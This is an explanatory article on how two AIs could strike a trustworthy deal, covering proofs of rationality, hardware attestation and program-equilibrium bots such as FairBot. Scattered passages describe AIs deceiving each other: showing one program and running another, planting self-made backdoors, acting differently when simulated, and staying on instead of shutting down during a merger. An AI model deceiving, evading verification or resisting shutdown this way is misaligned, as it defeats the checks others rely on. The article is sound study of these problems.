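# Bargaining between AIs: whether they must prove their rationality, and how a protocol can make cheating help the other side

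## The exchange that raised the question, and the terms it needs

Bargaining between AIs is the problem of how two artificial agents with different goals can agree on a deal that benefits both, and how each can rely on the other to carry it out. The topic belongs partly to AI safety research and partly to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two companies would sign a contract and rely on a court to enforce it, but two AIs more capable than any court would need a substitute. One possible substitute is for each AI to prove to the other that it is rational. People who have thought about the problem disagree on whether anyone could trust such a proof and whether the deal needs one.

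The disagreement appears in brief in a June 2017 comment thread on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI. Vladimir Slepnev, who writes there as cousin_it, had posted *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, which addressed a slightly different question. He argued that an AI deciding whether to cooperate with another AI faces the same difficulty as an AI deciding whether to rewrite itself, because each has to rely on a program about as complex as itself, which it cannot fully understand. He suggested that an AI might as well judge a proposed rewrite of itself with the same code it uses to judge other AIs.

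*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, which Slepnev posted the same day, contains the toy model behind this idea. A program is asked either whether it wants some chocolate or whether it accepts another program, whose source code it can read, as its successor. It wins if it and every program in the line of accepted successors say yes to chocolate. A program that refuses all successors wins, but it can never improve. A program that accepts only exact copies of itself also wins, but it rejects any successor with even one altered line of code. The natural next design accepts any successor that it can prove, in ordinary arithmetic, to be a winner. This design rejects its own copy, because accepting it would require arithmetic to prove that whatever arithmetic proves about winners is true, and Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot establish its own reliability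 in that way. Slepnev then offered a looser test that avoids this problem (roughly, that the successor cannot fail sooner than the program accepting it). Still, the example shows that a plain demand for proof can fail even when nobody lies and all the code is visible.

In the thread under *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, a commenter objected that an AI has a harder time verifying a stranger's goals than its own successor's. An AI that builds its successor knows which goals it gave it. When two AIs meet, one can announce its goals and send its source code as evidence, but the other has no reason to believe it, because anyone can fake source code. The commenter thought this problem gets worse as both AIs get more advanced, and concluded (while admitting that this was too strong) that any two sufficiently advanced agents will go to war.

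Others disputed the conclusion, mostly because war wastes resources that the two could have shared. One of them went further and argued that a benevolent AI and a paperclip maximiser, the field's stock example of an AI with a goal that nobody else shares, would immediately merge into a single AI with combined goals, provided that both reasoned correctly about decisions. The sceptic asked how anyone could be sure that a paperclip maximiser would reason correctly. The answer was that a superintelligence would find a way to prove it. The sceptic replied that a superintelligence able to prove its rationality could also fake any such proof.

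At this point the defence changed. Instead of insisting that a proof was possible, it described a merger that was supposed to work without one:

1. The two AIs bargain over the design of a joint AI, using any means of communication.
2. They build it in a place that both of them monitor.
3. They gradually transfer all their resources to it.
4. Both original AIs shut down, and the new AI pursues their combined goals.

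According to this comment, the AIs don't need to prove they are rational, because they can design the process so that "any deviation will help the opposing side". A deviation here is any departure from the agreed steps, whether from malice, error or irrationality. If every deviation helps the other side, that side doesn't need to know why its opponent might deviate. Each AI would still want to know that its opponent acts in its own interest if the protocol only made cheating unprofitable, because that deters only self-interested opponents.

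The second step also achieves more than the comment claims, because the merger makes both parties creators of the new AI. The sceptic had granted that a creator knows its creation, and another commenter had added that a creator can build a new agent inside a virtual machine and inspect it there in detail, so faked source code is not a worry. The new AI is a joint successor, meaning an AI that both parties design, build while watching each other, and give their resources to, so neither has to take the other's word for what it contains. But the second step cannot make the two original AIs any less strange to each other, and they are the ones who have to hand over the resources and switch themselves off.

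The sceptic pointed to that gap, objecting that one party could simply stay on during a simultaneous shutdown. The sceptic added that, in their business experience, almost every deal had included some cheating, each time of a new sort. The reply was that humans do not have to write the merging process themselves, because an AI could devise a very secure one. This reply is weak because the intelligence used to design the process could also be used to find holes in it. The comment also does not explain how a deviation would help the other side. One obvious way would be a rule for what the joint successor does if one party fails to transfer its resources, but the four steps include no such rule. A later commenter who defended peaceful bargaining conceded that "we know almost nothing about it" and expected all sorts of deception. Both sides of the thread made strong claims, but neither gave an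 argument that would settle the matter.

### Utility, equilibrium and surplus

Both sides of the exchange lean on a few ideas from game theory. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that the agent prefers. When the agent is unsure what will happen, it weights each number by the probability of that outcome and picks the action with the highest total. The numbers record one agent's preferences and carry no common unit, so it makes no sense on its face to add one agent's utility to another's. A commenter raised this against the merger, saying that there is no way to combine two utility functions. The answer was a weighted sum. The joint successor would maximise

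U = w · U_A + (1 − w) · U_B

where U_A and U_B are the utility functions of the two original AIs and w is a number between 0 and 1. The choice of w settles how much each side's goals count, and the AIs have to bargain over it. The formula therefore describes what an agreement could look like without telling the parties which agreement to make.

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of a deal that both sides want but neither can rely on. Suppose AI A and AI B each hold a stock of resources worth 1 unit to its owner and 3 units to the other, because each has what the other is short of. They agree to swap. Each then has to decide whether to hand over its stock or keep it, without seeing the other's decision.

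| | B hands over | B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| A hands over | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A keeps | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B hands over, A gets 4 by keeping and 3 by handing over. If B keeps, A gets 1 by keeping and 0 by handing over. Keeping is better for A either way, and the same reasoning applies to B, so both keep and each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would have got if both had honoured the deal.

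Game theorists call that result a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. The swap is not an equilibrium, because either AI gains by backing out of it alone. Talking does not help by itself, because a promise changes none of the numbers in the table, though one commenter in the 2017 thread held that prisoners who can communicate are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. Another commenter argued more convincingly that each party needs a precommitment the other can verify, which means binding itself in advance to a course of action. On this account, enforced property rights provide that commitment in a market economy.

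Two more quantities describe what is at stake. The no-deal payoff is what a party would get if the two made no agreement, here 1 for each AI. The surplus is what the parties gain together from the deal, over the sum of their no-deal payoffs. The completed swap yields 6 in total, so the surplus is 6 − 2 = 4. (Adding the payoffs is legitimate here only because the table measures them in units of resources, and assumes that each AI values every further unit equally.)

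No-deal payoffs can be very unequal. In one case from the thread, an AI could switch off a paperclip maximiser, but only by a war that destroys X units of resources. The defender of the merger said the AI should instead merge and spend X/2 on paperclips. If there are 100 units in total and X = 20, the stronger AI gets 80 without a deal and the paperclip maximiser gets nothing. A deal saves the 20 units, which are the surplus. Splitting the surplus evenly leaves 90 for the stronger AI's goals and 10 for paperclips, so both do better than by fighting.

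The definition of equilibrium doesn't single out the even split, though. Suppose each AI names the share of the 20 units it wants. If the two demands add up to 20 or less, each AI gets what it demanded, and otherwise there is no deal. Ten and ten is a Nash equilibrium. So is nineteen and one, since the AI with one unit would wreck the deal by asking for more. Both AIs demanding all 20 is also an equilibrium, one that ends in a fight, because neither can gain by backing down alone.

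This is a known weakness of the concept. On AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety research, the host interviewed Caspar Oesterheld, who researches cooperation between AIs. The host complained that Nash equilibria are hard to compute, that it is hard to see how players would reach one, and that game theory has no satisfactory way to handle communication. Oesterheld answered that he works explicitly on the problem of choosing among equilibria.

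*When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) defines an outcome as costly conflict if there is another outcome that all the agents involved prefer. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) A failed deal that leaves a surplus unclaimed may fit this definition, and two AIs that both keep their stocks in the table above fit it exactly. One claim the paper examines is that AGIs might not avoid such conflict, however capable they are. The defender of the merger ruled this out more or less by definition, holding that agents who predictably miss a gain open to both of them do not deserve to be called rational.

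### Four things an AI might have to prove

That last move shows that the two sides meant different things by "rational". The sceptic defined it in passing as always cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, while the defender took it to include the ability to precommit. On the textbook account, an agent is rational if it chooses what best serves its own goals, and such an agent keeps its stock in the game above. It helps to separate four things that one AI might ask another to prove.

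A request to "prove that you are rational" could be about any of four things. The most literal is competence, meaning that the AI pursues its goals well, whatever they are, and does not blunder. The second is the goals themselves, which are independent of competence, since even a paperclip maximiser could be highly competent. The third is which code the AI runs. Engineers call evidence of this attestation, and it is usually a statement signed by the machine's hardware. The fourth is conduct, meaning what the AI will actually do at each step of this particular deal. The other party cares about conduct, and the other three matter to it mainly because they help predict conduct.

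An AI's competence is a poor guide to whether it will cooperate. Suppose that in the swap A gives B a perfect, unforgeable proof that it always chooses what is best by its own goals, and that its payoffs are the ones in the table. B now knows that A will keep its stock, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. A's proof of rationality is therefore also proof that it will cheat. Conversely, a one-line program that always hands over its stock has almost no competence, but anyone who can confirm that the machine runs it can be certain what it will do in the swap.

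Code is a more promising way to predict conduct, because a program's behaviour follows from its code and its inputs. But predicting that behaviour may require a calculation that the other AI cannot carry out. One commenter in the 2017 thread made this point about successors built in a virtual machine, whose creator has the true code but remains uncertain about what it implies. An AI might also show its code and later run something different. A proof of competence could therefore be genuine and still leave B no safer, which is a separate problem from the sceptic's worry about forgery.

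There are four views on what to do about this. The sceptic thinks no proof of rationality could be trusted, since an AI clever enough to produce one could also forge one. Work on programs that read each other's source code supports a more hopeful view, that an AI can sometimes prove its conduct directly without having to prove that it is rational. The defender of the merger thought that a well-built protocol makes proof unnecessary. Some bargaining theorists would question whether an AI should want to look rational at all, because a threat that would be irrational to carry out is more frightening from a bargainer who may be irrational. Which view holds up depends on who has to move last when the resources change hands, who holds the deposits (things of value that a party forfeits if it deviates), what the two AIs can check about each other and about the joint successor, and what stays hidden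 from them.

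## The view that no proof of rationality could be trusted

The sceptic in the 2017 thread made several remarks about proof and suspicion without joining them into one argument. The strongest version has four steps:

1. An AI gains by seeming trustworthy, whether or not it is.
2. The skill an AI needs to prove how it will behave is also the skill it needs to counterfeit such a proof.
3. So the more capable two AIs are, the less either can learn from the other's proof, and the more suspicious each should be.
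4. An AI that cannot tell an honest partner from a cheat, and could lose everything to a cheat, is safer striking first.

If all four hold, two sufficiently advanced AIs will fight even when both would have kept their word.

The swap of resources described earlier supports the first step. A is 3 units better off if B hands over its stock, whatever A does itself, so an honest A and a cheating A both want B to believe them and will make the same promise. Promises do carry information in some other situations, such as when two drivers want to keep to the same side of the road and have no reason to lie about which side they will take. In the swap, though, B needs evidence that an honest AI can produce more easily than a cheat can.

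### Whether skill at proving is also skill at faking

The sceptic thinks no such evidence exists, but how often cheats try to fake it also depends on the other side. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) models mimics, who send false signals about themselves, and targets, who can spend effort on catching them. It finds that mimicry may be quite rare even when the stakes are very high, as long as detection is moderately accurate. The rate of mimicry in the model depends on how much the targets care about catching mimics, not on what the mimics want.

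A simple inspection game shows how this can happen. Suppose a check costs B 1 unit and catches a fake 80% of the time, and an undetected fake costs B 50 units. If A fakes often, B always checks. If A almost never fakes, B stops bothering. The balance lies where a check is just worth its cost, which is where

(rate of faking) × 0.8 × 50 = 1

so A fakes 2.5% of the time. B's average loss is 1.25 units. If the stakes for B rise to 500, B has more reason to check, the rate of faking falls to 0.25%, and the average loss is still 1.25. (All of this assumes that getting caught costs A at least a quarter of what a successful fake would gain.)

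The sceptic can reply that a check between two superintelligences would catch fewer than 80% of fakes. If it catches only 5%, the rate of faking rises to 40% and B's average loss to 20 units. Those figures hold only if getting caught hurts A nineteen times as much as success helps it. With a smaller penalty, A fakes every time. The sceptic's argument therefore depends on whether the check's accuracy collapses as both sides become more capable.

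One kind of evidence can be checked without trusting its source. George Necula, a computer scientist then at Carnegie Mellon University, developed a method for running programs from untrusted sources. In *Proof-Carrying Code*, he describes how a program's producer supplies a formal proof that the program obeys a stated safety policy, and the host computer checks the proof before running the program. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, by Necula and Lee, applies this method to the kernel, the core of an operating system. The kernel publishes its policy, each application includes a proof, and the kernel validates the proof without using cryptography or consulting a third party.

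Checking a proof is routine, even though finding it may take great ability, because the checker only has to confirm that each line follows from earlier lines by an allowed rule. If the rules are sound and the checker has no bugs, even a superintelligence can't produce a proof of a false statement that the checker will accept. A superintelligence might find a bug in a checker, but a checker can be a short program that both sides have studied. The second step of the argument is therefore false for formal proofs about programs. This leaves open whether the important facts about an AI can be proved this way.

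### What Rice's theorem rules out

A theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 seems to imply that AIs cannot prove their rationality to each other. If some programs behave in a certain way, such as handing over the stock, and others don't, then no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it behaves that way. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, points out that the theorem covers only behaviour, meaning the outputs a program gives for its inputs. An algorithm can settle a question about how a program is written, such as whether its description has at most 100 states.

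*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) explains the theorem with a program built to defeat its tester. In the swap, suppose B has a perfect tester, which reads any program and correctly predicts whether it will hand over the stock or keep it. A writes a program that runs B's tester on its own code and then does the opposite of the prediction. Either prediction would be wrong, so B's tester cannot be perfect. The paper's formal proof instead uses the halting problem, the problem of telling whether a given program ever stops. A could write a program that runs some other program and hands over the stock only once that program stops. Anyone who could always tell whether A's program hands over the stock could also tell whether the other program stops, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do that in general.

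Real computers have finite memory, so in principle someone could check every state they can reach. Melo and colleagues answer that this would take a much bigger computer than the one being checked, and that checking the bigger computer would take one bigger still. This is a problem for two AIs of about equal power, since neither has the larger computer.

However, Rice's theorem only rules out a tester that correctly answers yes or no for every program. B can use a tester that sometimes answers "I can't tell", and treat that answer as a no. An AI that wants the deal then has a reason to submit a program that is easy to check. Melo and colleagues show that a designer can build infinitely many programs with guaranteed behaviour by starting from a finite set of parts proven to behave that way and joining them only by operations that preserve the behaviour.

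They also describe a filter that works on programs with no guarantee of their own. A judge function inspects each output of a model and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. The whole system then satisfies the judge however bad the model is, provided that the model always finishes its calculation. The hard part is writing the judge. Nobody knows how to write one for "this AI is benevolent", but writing one for "this program orders the transfer of the agreed stock by noon" is an ordinary programming task, and in a bargain that is closer to what the other side wants to know.

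Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes an earlier claim by Alfonseca and colleagues that Rice's theorem makes traits such as being contained or moral undecidable. Fox finds that the theorem cannot in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has a given trait, so deciding this is not necessarily impossible. This weakens the sceptic's mathematical argument but does not provide a working test.

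Gumbau Mezquita argues the opposite in a single-author preprint. He says that even a correct certificate expires when an AI rewrites itself, because no algorithm can tell in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next modification. He holds that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting certificate, and that such a system is no longer general. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a permanent guarantee about a whole AI, but a much smaller one for a bargain. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a verifier can sometimes certify one fixed system at one moment, and he lists proof-carrying code among the methods that achieve safety by giving something up, such as generality. An AI could give up generality only in the small program that carries out the deal, and that program has to stay unchanged only until the deal is done.

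Language models can already write some programs of this kind. In the programming language Dafny, the programmer states what the code should do and an automatic checker verifies that it does. DafnyBench tests whether a model can restore the hints for the checker that were removed from 782 Dafny programs. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), Claude 3 Opus scored 68% when the benchmark came out. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best single model in a later re-evaluation scored about 89%. For tasks where models must write the code as well as the proof, *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports success rates of 82.2% in Dafny, 44.2% in Verus (which verifies Rust programs) and 26.8% in Lean (which mathematicians use for formal proofs). Newer models have come out since these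 tests. The tasks also come with the specification already written, so they don't test whether two suspicious parties could agree on one.

### The program on show and the program that runs

Even a perfect proof about a program doesn't show that an AI actually runs that program. *Proof of Collusion*, a LessWrong post, describes AIs that use formal proofs and cryptography to convince each other that they will cooperate. It quotes a comment by Nisan Stiennon, who points out that these methods show only that an AI possesses a cooperative program. He imagines himself as an AI that writes a program which cooperates if and only if its partner does. He shows the program to the partner and claims it is his source code. The partner cooperates, but he defects.

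In this story, the AI can give a genuine proof about the cooperative program and falsely claim "this is my source code". That claim is about a machine, so mathematics about the program cannot settle it. Part of the sceptic's objection therefore survives, even though an AI cannot fake the proof itself.

The usual reply is that the code a machine runs is a physical fact, which other parties can investigate like any other. They could, for instance, connect instruments to the processor, read out the memory and reconstruct the program. That is hardly practical for a large AI spread over many machines, and it requires the AI to let a rival take its hardware apart. Stiennon himself thought that a combination of measures could solve the problem, such as secure boot, secure enclaves (protected areas of a processor) and audits of chip factories.

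Attestation is the existing technology closest to this. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, set out its general structure for the internet's main standards body, and Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain one version in detail, a feature of processors made by the company AMD. (The three work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field.) If A wanted to convince B of what it is running, the process would go roughly like this:

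1. **Measured boot.** When A's machine starts, code in read-only memory computes a hash of the next piece of software before starting it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the input changes. That piece of software then measures the next one, and so on up to the operating system. No layer may alter the record of its own measurement. AMD's version uses a separate small processor on the chip, which measures the starting contents of a protected virtual machine page by page. Each new fingerprint also covers the one before it, so loading the same pages in a different order gives a different result.
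2. **A fresh challenge.** B sends a random number, which A's program has to include in its answer. This stops A from replaying an old report. The program can also include a fingerprint of the key it uses for encrypted messages, so that B knows it is talking to the measured program and not to another one beside it.
3. **A signed report.** The chip puts the fingerprint, its firmware version and the data from the previous step into a report of about a kilobyte, and signs it with a secret key. AMD's design derives this key from secrets that the factory fuses into each chip, and no software is supposed to be able to read them.
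4. **The root key.** B checks the signature against a certificate for that particular chip. A second key signs that certificate, and AMD's root key vouches for the second key. B should keep its own copy of the root key, because an attacker on the network could otherwise substitute a false one.
5. **The comparison.** B builds the program it expects to find, computes the fingerprint, and compares it with the one in the report. The two match only if B can reproduce the program byte for byte.

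If every part works, Stiennon's trick fails. An AI that showed one program and launched another would send a report with the wrong fingerprint. It could not forge a better one by being clever, since it would need the chip's secret key or a way to break the signature scheme. (Cryptographers believe such schemes are secure but have not proved it, which matters more when the attacker is a superintelligence.)

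### Where attestation stops

Asad and colleagues describe the report's limits. It identifies the code but does not show that the code is correct, so a faithful measurement of a program with a secret flaw looks as good as any other. The report covers only what the machine loaded at launch. It does not cover attacks on the program while it runs, or anything the machine fetches later from a disk or a network, unless the launched program checks that material itself. The technology also does not keep a program running, so whoever controls the machine can stop the program at any time, including halfway through a deal.

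A report also covers only the machine that produced it. A can run the agreed program on one computer and plan a betrayal on another. One suggestion on LessWrong was to make the other party use its spare computing power on a hard but easily checked puzzle, so that none is left for plotting. This requires knowing how much computing power the other party has. An AI that had found a faster way to solve the puzzle would have computing power left over, and an honest AI that gave up all its spare capacity would be exposed to attack.

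Physical control of the hardware is a more basic problem. AMD designed its system for customers who rent computers in the cloud and don't trust the hosting company's software. As Asad and colleagues explain, the design still relies on that company not to attack the chips physically. When two AIs bargain, the party under suspicion controls the machine and could carry out such an attack.

This is a practical weakness. In research from 2025 and 2026, several teams showed that someone with physical access to a machine can extract secrets the hardware is supposed to protect. SecurityWeek reported that one such attack, TEE.fail, works against the latest protected environments from both Intel and AMD, and that both companies consider physical attacks outside the scope of their products' protection. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security announcement, confirms that the new research did not change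 the company's position. *TEE Anchor* (2026) adds that machines in tightly guarded places, such as cloud providers' data centres, resist these attacks better. Asad and colleagues, however, describe a separate attack that used only software to recover the root secret of an older generation of AMD chips, which made it possible to forge reports from them.

Attestation is weak evidence if the machine sits in A's own building, and considerably stronger if A cannot reach it without B noticing. Both parties also have to trust whoever made the chip. Two companies today can both rely on AMD, but an AI that controls its own chip factory could issue itself any certificate it liked, which is why Stiennon's list includes factory audits. Tim Freeman proposes that an AI rebuild itself under the other side's supervision. This avoids relying on hardware that one side prepared alone, but the new AI could still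 have hidden flaws.

### Known code with unknown aims

Suppose the hardware is sound and B knows exactly what A is running. If A is a neural network, B has a very long list of numbers, the weights that training produced, and a short piece of ordinary code that reveals almost nothing about what A wants. This objection is stronger than the worry about forged source code because it applies even when A is completely open.

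Testing every possible input does not solve the problem. Melo and colleagues note that a network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its calculation, so Rice's theorem is no obstacle. If its input is L bits long, a checker could in principle try all 2^L inputs. But an input of 1,000 bits, about the length of a short sentence, already allows roughly 10^301 possibilities. And if the network runs in a loop as an agent that acts, receives the result and acts again, it is no longer guaranteed to finish unless the designer imposes a limit.

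The alternative is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network. As of 2026, researchers can find some of the concepts that a large model represents and trace parts of the calculation behind particular answers. They are still far from being able to determine a model's aims or rule out that it would behave differently in an untested situation. *Proof of Collusion* calls current AI systems largely black boxes, but suggests that future AIs may be able to verify properties of their own weights. It also raises the possibility that an AI could plant a backdoor in itself that no feasible amount of computation could find. One commenter there expected formal verification of neural networks to be extremely hard. The successes with Dafny are consistent with this, because they involve conventional programs with a written specification.

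The sceptic is right, for now, that nobody can prove the aims of a large neural network, and demanding that proof would block every deal. But the network could prove how it will act if it hands its part of the deal to a small conventional program that it can no longer override. That program would have to control the actual resources, because otherwise a proof about it would not show B what will happen to them.

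### Whether suspicion leads to war

The last step of the sceptic's argument does not follow from the others. If an AI trusts nothing its opponent shows it, it can decline to trade instead of going to war. In the swap, that leaves each side with 1 unit, which is a poor result.

Striking first makes sense only under further conditions. Suppose a successful deal is worth 60 to B, a surprise attack is worth 40, and being cheated is worth 0. If p is the probability that A is a cheat, the deal is worth 60 × (1 − p) to B on average. The attack is better than the deal only when p is above one third, so B can accept the deal without being nearly certain that A is honest. And if refusing the deal and keeping up its defences is worth 45 to B, attacking is never its best choice, however suspicious it is.

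The sceptic's best reply is that staying on guard may not be worth 45. If whoever attacks first wins, it is worth little, and each AI also has to worry that the other will attack out of fear. A might be honest and believe that B is honest too, but still attack because it expects B to put p above one third. Better proof would help by lowering p. Making a surprise attack less likely to succeed would also help, for example by spreading resources over many places or keeping the means to retaliate.

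## The view that programs can prove what they will do

If two AIs each hand their side of a deal to a small program that the other side can read, each program can read the other before it acts. The AIs can then make promises that depend on each other, such as "my program will hand over my stock if yours will hand over yours". In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) worked out what such promises can achieve. He started from the mathematician John von Neumann's idea that a computer program is both a list of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare.

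In Tennenholtz's model, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's text and then picks its player's action. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one while the other's stays the same. The model assumes that the program shown to the other program is the one that runs, which in practice would need something like attestation.

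### A program that trades only with its copy

In the swap of resources, where each AI gets 3 if both hand over their stock and 1 if both keep it, suppose both AIs submit this program:

*If the other program's text is identical to mine, hand over the stock. Otherwise, keep it.*

The two texts match, so both programs hand over their stock and each AI gets 3. If B submits anything else, A's program finds a difference and keeps its stock, and B gets at most 1. Neither AI therefore has a reason to switch. The swap now has an equilibrium in which both sides cooperate, even though the AIs meet only once and no court enforces the deal. Conitzer and Oesterheld note in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (2023) that others had found the same program in the 1980s.

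The program also protects its owner, because it never hands over to a program that keeps. B does no better by deviating, and if it does deviate, A still gets at least 1, its no-deal payoff, though A loses the 2 units it would have gained from the completed swap.

The weakness is that the program compares text and ignores what the text does. Suppose A's copy has an extra space at the end of a line, which doesn't change how the program runs. Each AI's program still finds a difference and keeps its stock, so both AIs get 1 instead of 3. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of an added comment, which also prevents cooperation. In a 2026 episode of AXRP, Filan's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld imagined one player writing "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" while the other writes "if they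 are different, defect, else cooperate". These two programs would also defect against each other.

Two AIs that can talk could agree on an exact text beforehand, as Oesterheld acknowledged. That would be easy for two-line programs but much harder if each program also had to manage its owner's affairs, since the owners would need different code. One fix is to give each program a list of acceptable partners, but somebody has to work out in advance which programs belong on the list.

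### A program that looks for a proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) introduces a program called FairBot, which hands over if it can prove that the other program will hand over to it, and otherwise keeps. It looks for the proof in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can also express statements about programs. As long as these axioms prove only true statements, nobody can cheat FairBot, because it hands over only if it has proved that the other program will too.

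It is less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. A's program hands over if it can prove that B's will, and B's hands over if it can prove that A's will. Both handing over would be consistent with these rules, and apparently both keeping would be too. A theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 shows which outcome occurs.

Löb's theorem concerns any formal system that includes Peano arithmetic. Let P be a statement in the system, and write □P for "the system contains a proof of P". The theorem is:

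If the system proves □P → P, then the system proves P.

This is surprising because it seems that a sound system should be able to prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" for every P. But when P is 0 = 1, the formula amounts to the claim that the system is consistent, which Gödel showed such a system can't prove. The program in Slepnev's chocolate game faces the same obstacle, but here it helps the AIs.

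Let *a* be the statement "A's FairBot hands over" and *b* the statement "B's FairBot hands over". The two programs may come from different programmers. The proof that both hand over has four steps:

1. From the code of the two programs, the system can prove □*a* → *b* and □*b* → *a*. If there is a proof that A's program hands over, B's program finds it and hands over, and the reverse.
2. A proof of "*a* and *b*" yields a proof of *a* and a proof of *b*. So □(*a* and *b*) → (□*a* and □*b*).
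3. Together, these give □(*a* and *b*) → (*a* and *b*).
4. This is the condition in Löb's theorem, with "*a* and *b*" as P. So the system proves "*a* and *b*".

Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other will hand over, and so both hand over. Barasz and colleagues credit Slepnev with the first proof of this result, in an unpublished draft.

The last step uses Löb's theorem and can seem to get cooperation out of nothing. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) explains in words how the theorem works. Logicians can construct a sentence Ψ that means "if this sentence has a proof, both programs will hand over". Suppose Ψ had a proof. The system could check that proof, and so could prove that Ψ has one. Together with Ψ, this would give a proof that both programs hand over, and by step 3 such a proof makes them hand over. So if Ψ has a proof,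 both programs hand over. This is Ψ itself, so the argument has proved Ψ. Since Ψ has a proof, both programs hand over.

Two FairBots are also in equilibrium. To get A's stock, B's program has to hand over B's, which gives B 3. Any other program leaves B with at most 1. Unlike the program that looks for an exact copy, FairBot can cooperate with a version of itself written in another programming language, and even with some versions that use a different formal system.

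Barasz and colleagues still faulted FairBot for handing over its stock to a program that hands over to everyone, when keeping it would have earned 4 instead of 3. Their improved design, PrudentBot, requires a second proof that the other program would keep its stock when facing a program that always keeps. FairBot and PrudentBot pass this test, but a program that hands over to everyone fails it.

The second proof needs slightly stronger axioms. FairBot keeps its stock when it faces a program that always keeps its own, because there is no proof that such a program will hand over. Showing that no such proof exists requires assuming that arithmetic is consistent, so PrudentBot adds that assumption as an axiom. Even PrudentBot is not the best reply to every opponent. No program could be, because for any program X, someone can write another program that hands over to everyone except X.

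### Friendly programs that defect

FairBot, as defined above, can search through infinitely many proofs, which no real computer can do. Critch and colleagues study versions that consider only proofs of up to k characters. Their program DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation") is FairBot with this limit. CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection") keeps its stock only if it finds a proof that its partner will keep.

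When k is large, two copies of CUPOD both keep their stock, while two copies of DUPOC both hand theirs over. This happens even though CUPOD seems the friendlier of the two and never takes advantage of a partner that hands over. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length explains both results. A proof that two CUPODs will keep their stock would make them keep it. By the theorem, such a proof therefore exists, and the CUPODs find it and act on it.

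Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two DUPOCs would do, and gave them about five minutes to discuss it in small groups. Around 95% wrongly guessed that the proof search would run out and both programs would defect. If trained people misjudge a pair of programs this short, two AIs would do better to prove what a program does against the particular program it will meet than to pick one because it looks cooperative.

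The limit on proof length, k, also matters. With k set at 10, CUPOD hands over even to a program that always keeps, because proving even something so obvious takes more than ten characters. With k at a billion, it finds the proof and keeps. Some pairings remained unsolved in the 2022 paper. For example, Critch and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that DUPOC would exploit CUPOD.

They also describe a program that hands over if it can prove "if I hand over, the other program will too". Such programs hand over to DUPOC and to each other, even though two of them might seem to be stuck, each waiting for the other to commit.

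Searching for proofs in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues answer that the theorem doesn't depend on the order, so a program could try the right proof first and finish in a fraction of a second. Two AIs that negotiate beforehand would need to find the proof only once and could then supply it to each other, much as an application supplies a proof to the kernel in Necula and Lee's design.

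### A program that simulates its partner

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) that proofs are a poor tool when the other program is a large neural network. One can still run such a program and see what it does. The obvious design runs the partner's program and copies its action, but two programs of this kind never finish when paired, because A's program runs B's, which runs A's, and so on.

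*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) offers a simple solution. Its program hands over at once with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs the other program and copies what it does.

When two such programs meet, every run has a chance ε of ending the chain. The chance that the chain is longer than n runs is (1 − ε)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the calculation finishes with probability 1. The average length is 1/ε, so if ε is 1%, a chain takes 100 runs on average, and only about one chain in 23,000 exceeds 1,000. The last program in the chain hands over, the program that ran it copies this, and so on back to the start. Both AIs therefore always hand over, even though each program hands over without looking only 1% of the time.

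The program's resistance to exploitation depends on ε. Let p be the probability that B's program hands over when it faces A's. A's program then hands over with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. B keeps the 1 unit that its own stock is worth to it with probability 1 − p, and gains 3 whenever A hands over, so its average payoff is

(1 − p) + 3[ε + (1 − ε)p] = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)p

If ε is below two thirds, B's expected payoff rises with p and reaches its maximum of 3 when B always hands over. B cannot do better than submit the same program as A, so the pair is an equilibrium. If B always keeps instead, and ε is 1%, B gets 1.03 and A gets 0.99 on average. A therefore loses 0.01 compared with having no deal, whereas FairBot would have lost nothing.

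This calculation assumes that B's program behaves in the simulation as it will in the real exchange. If the program could tell the difference, perhaps by reading a clock, it could hand over its stock in the simulation and keep it in the real exchange. A therefore has to give the simulated program exactly the inputs that the real one will get. B could also submit a program that never finishes, which would leave A's program stuck simulating it. Tennenholtz avoided this by allowing only programs without loops. The model in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* allows general programs and reduces the players' payoffs according to the computing time used.

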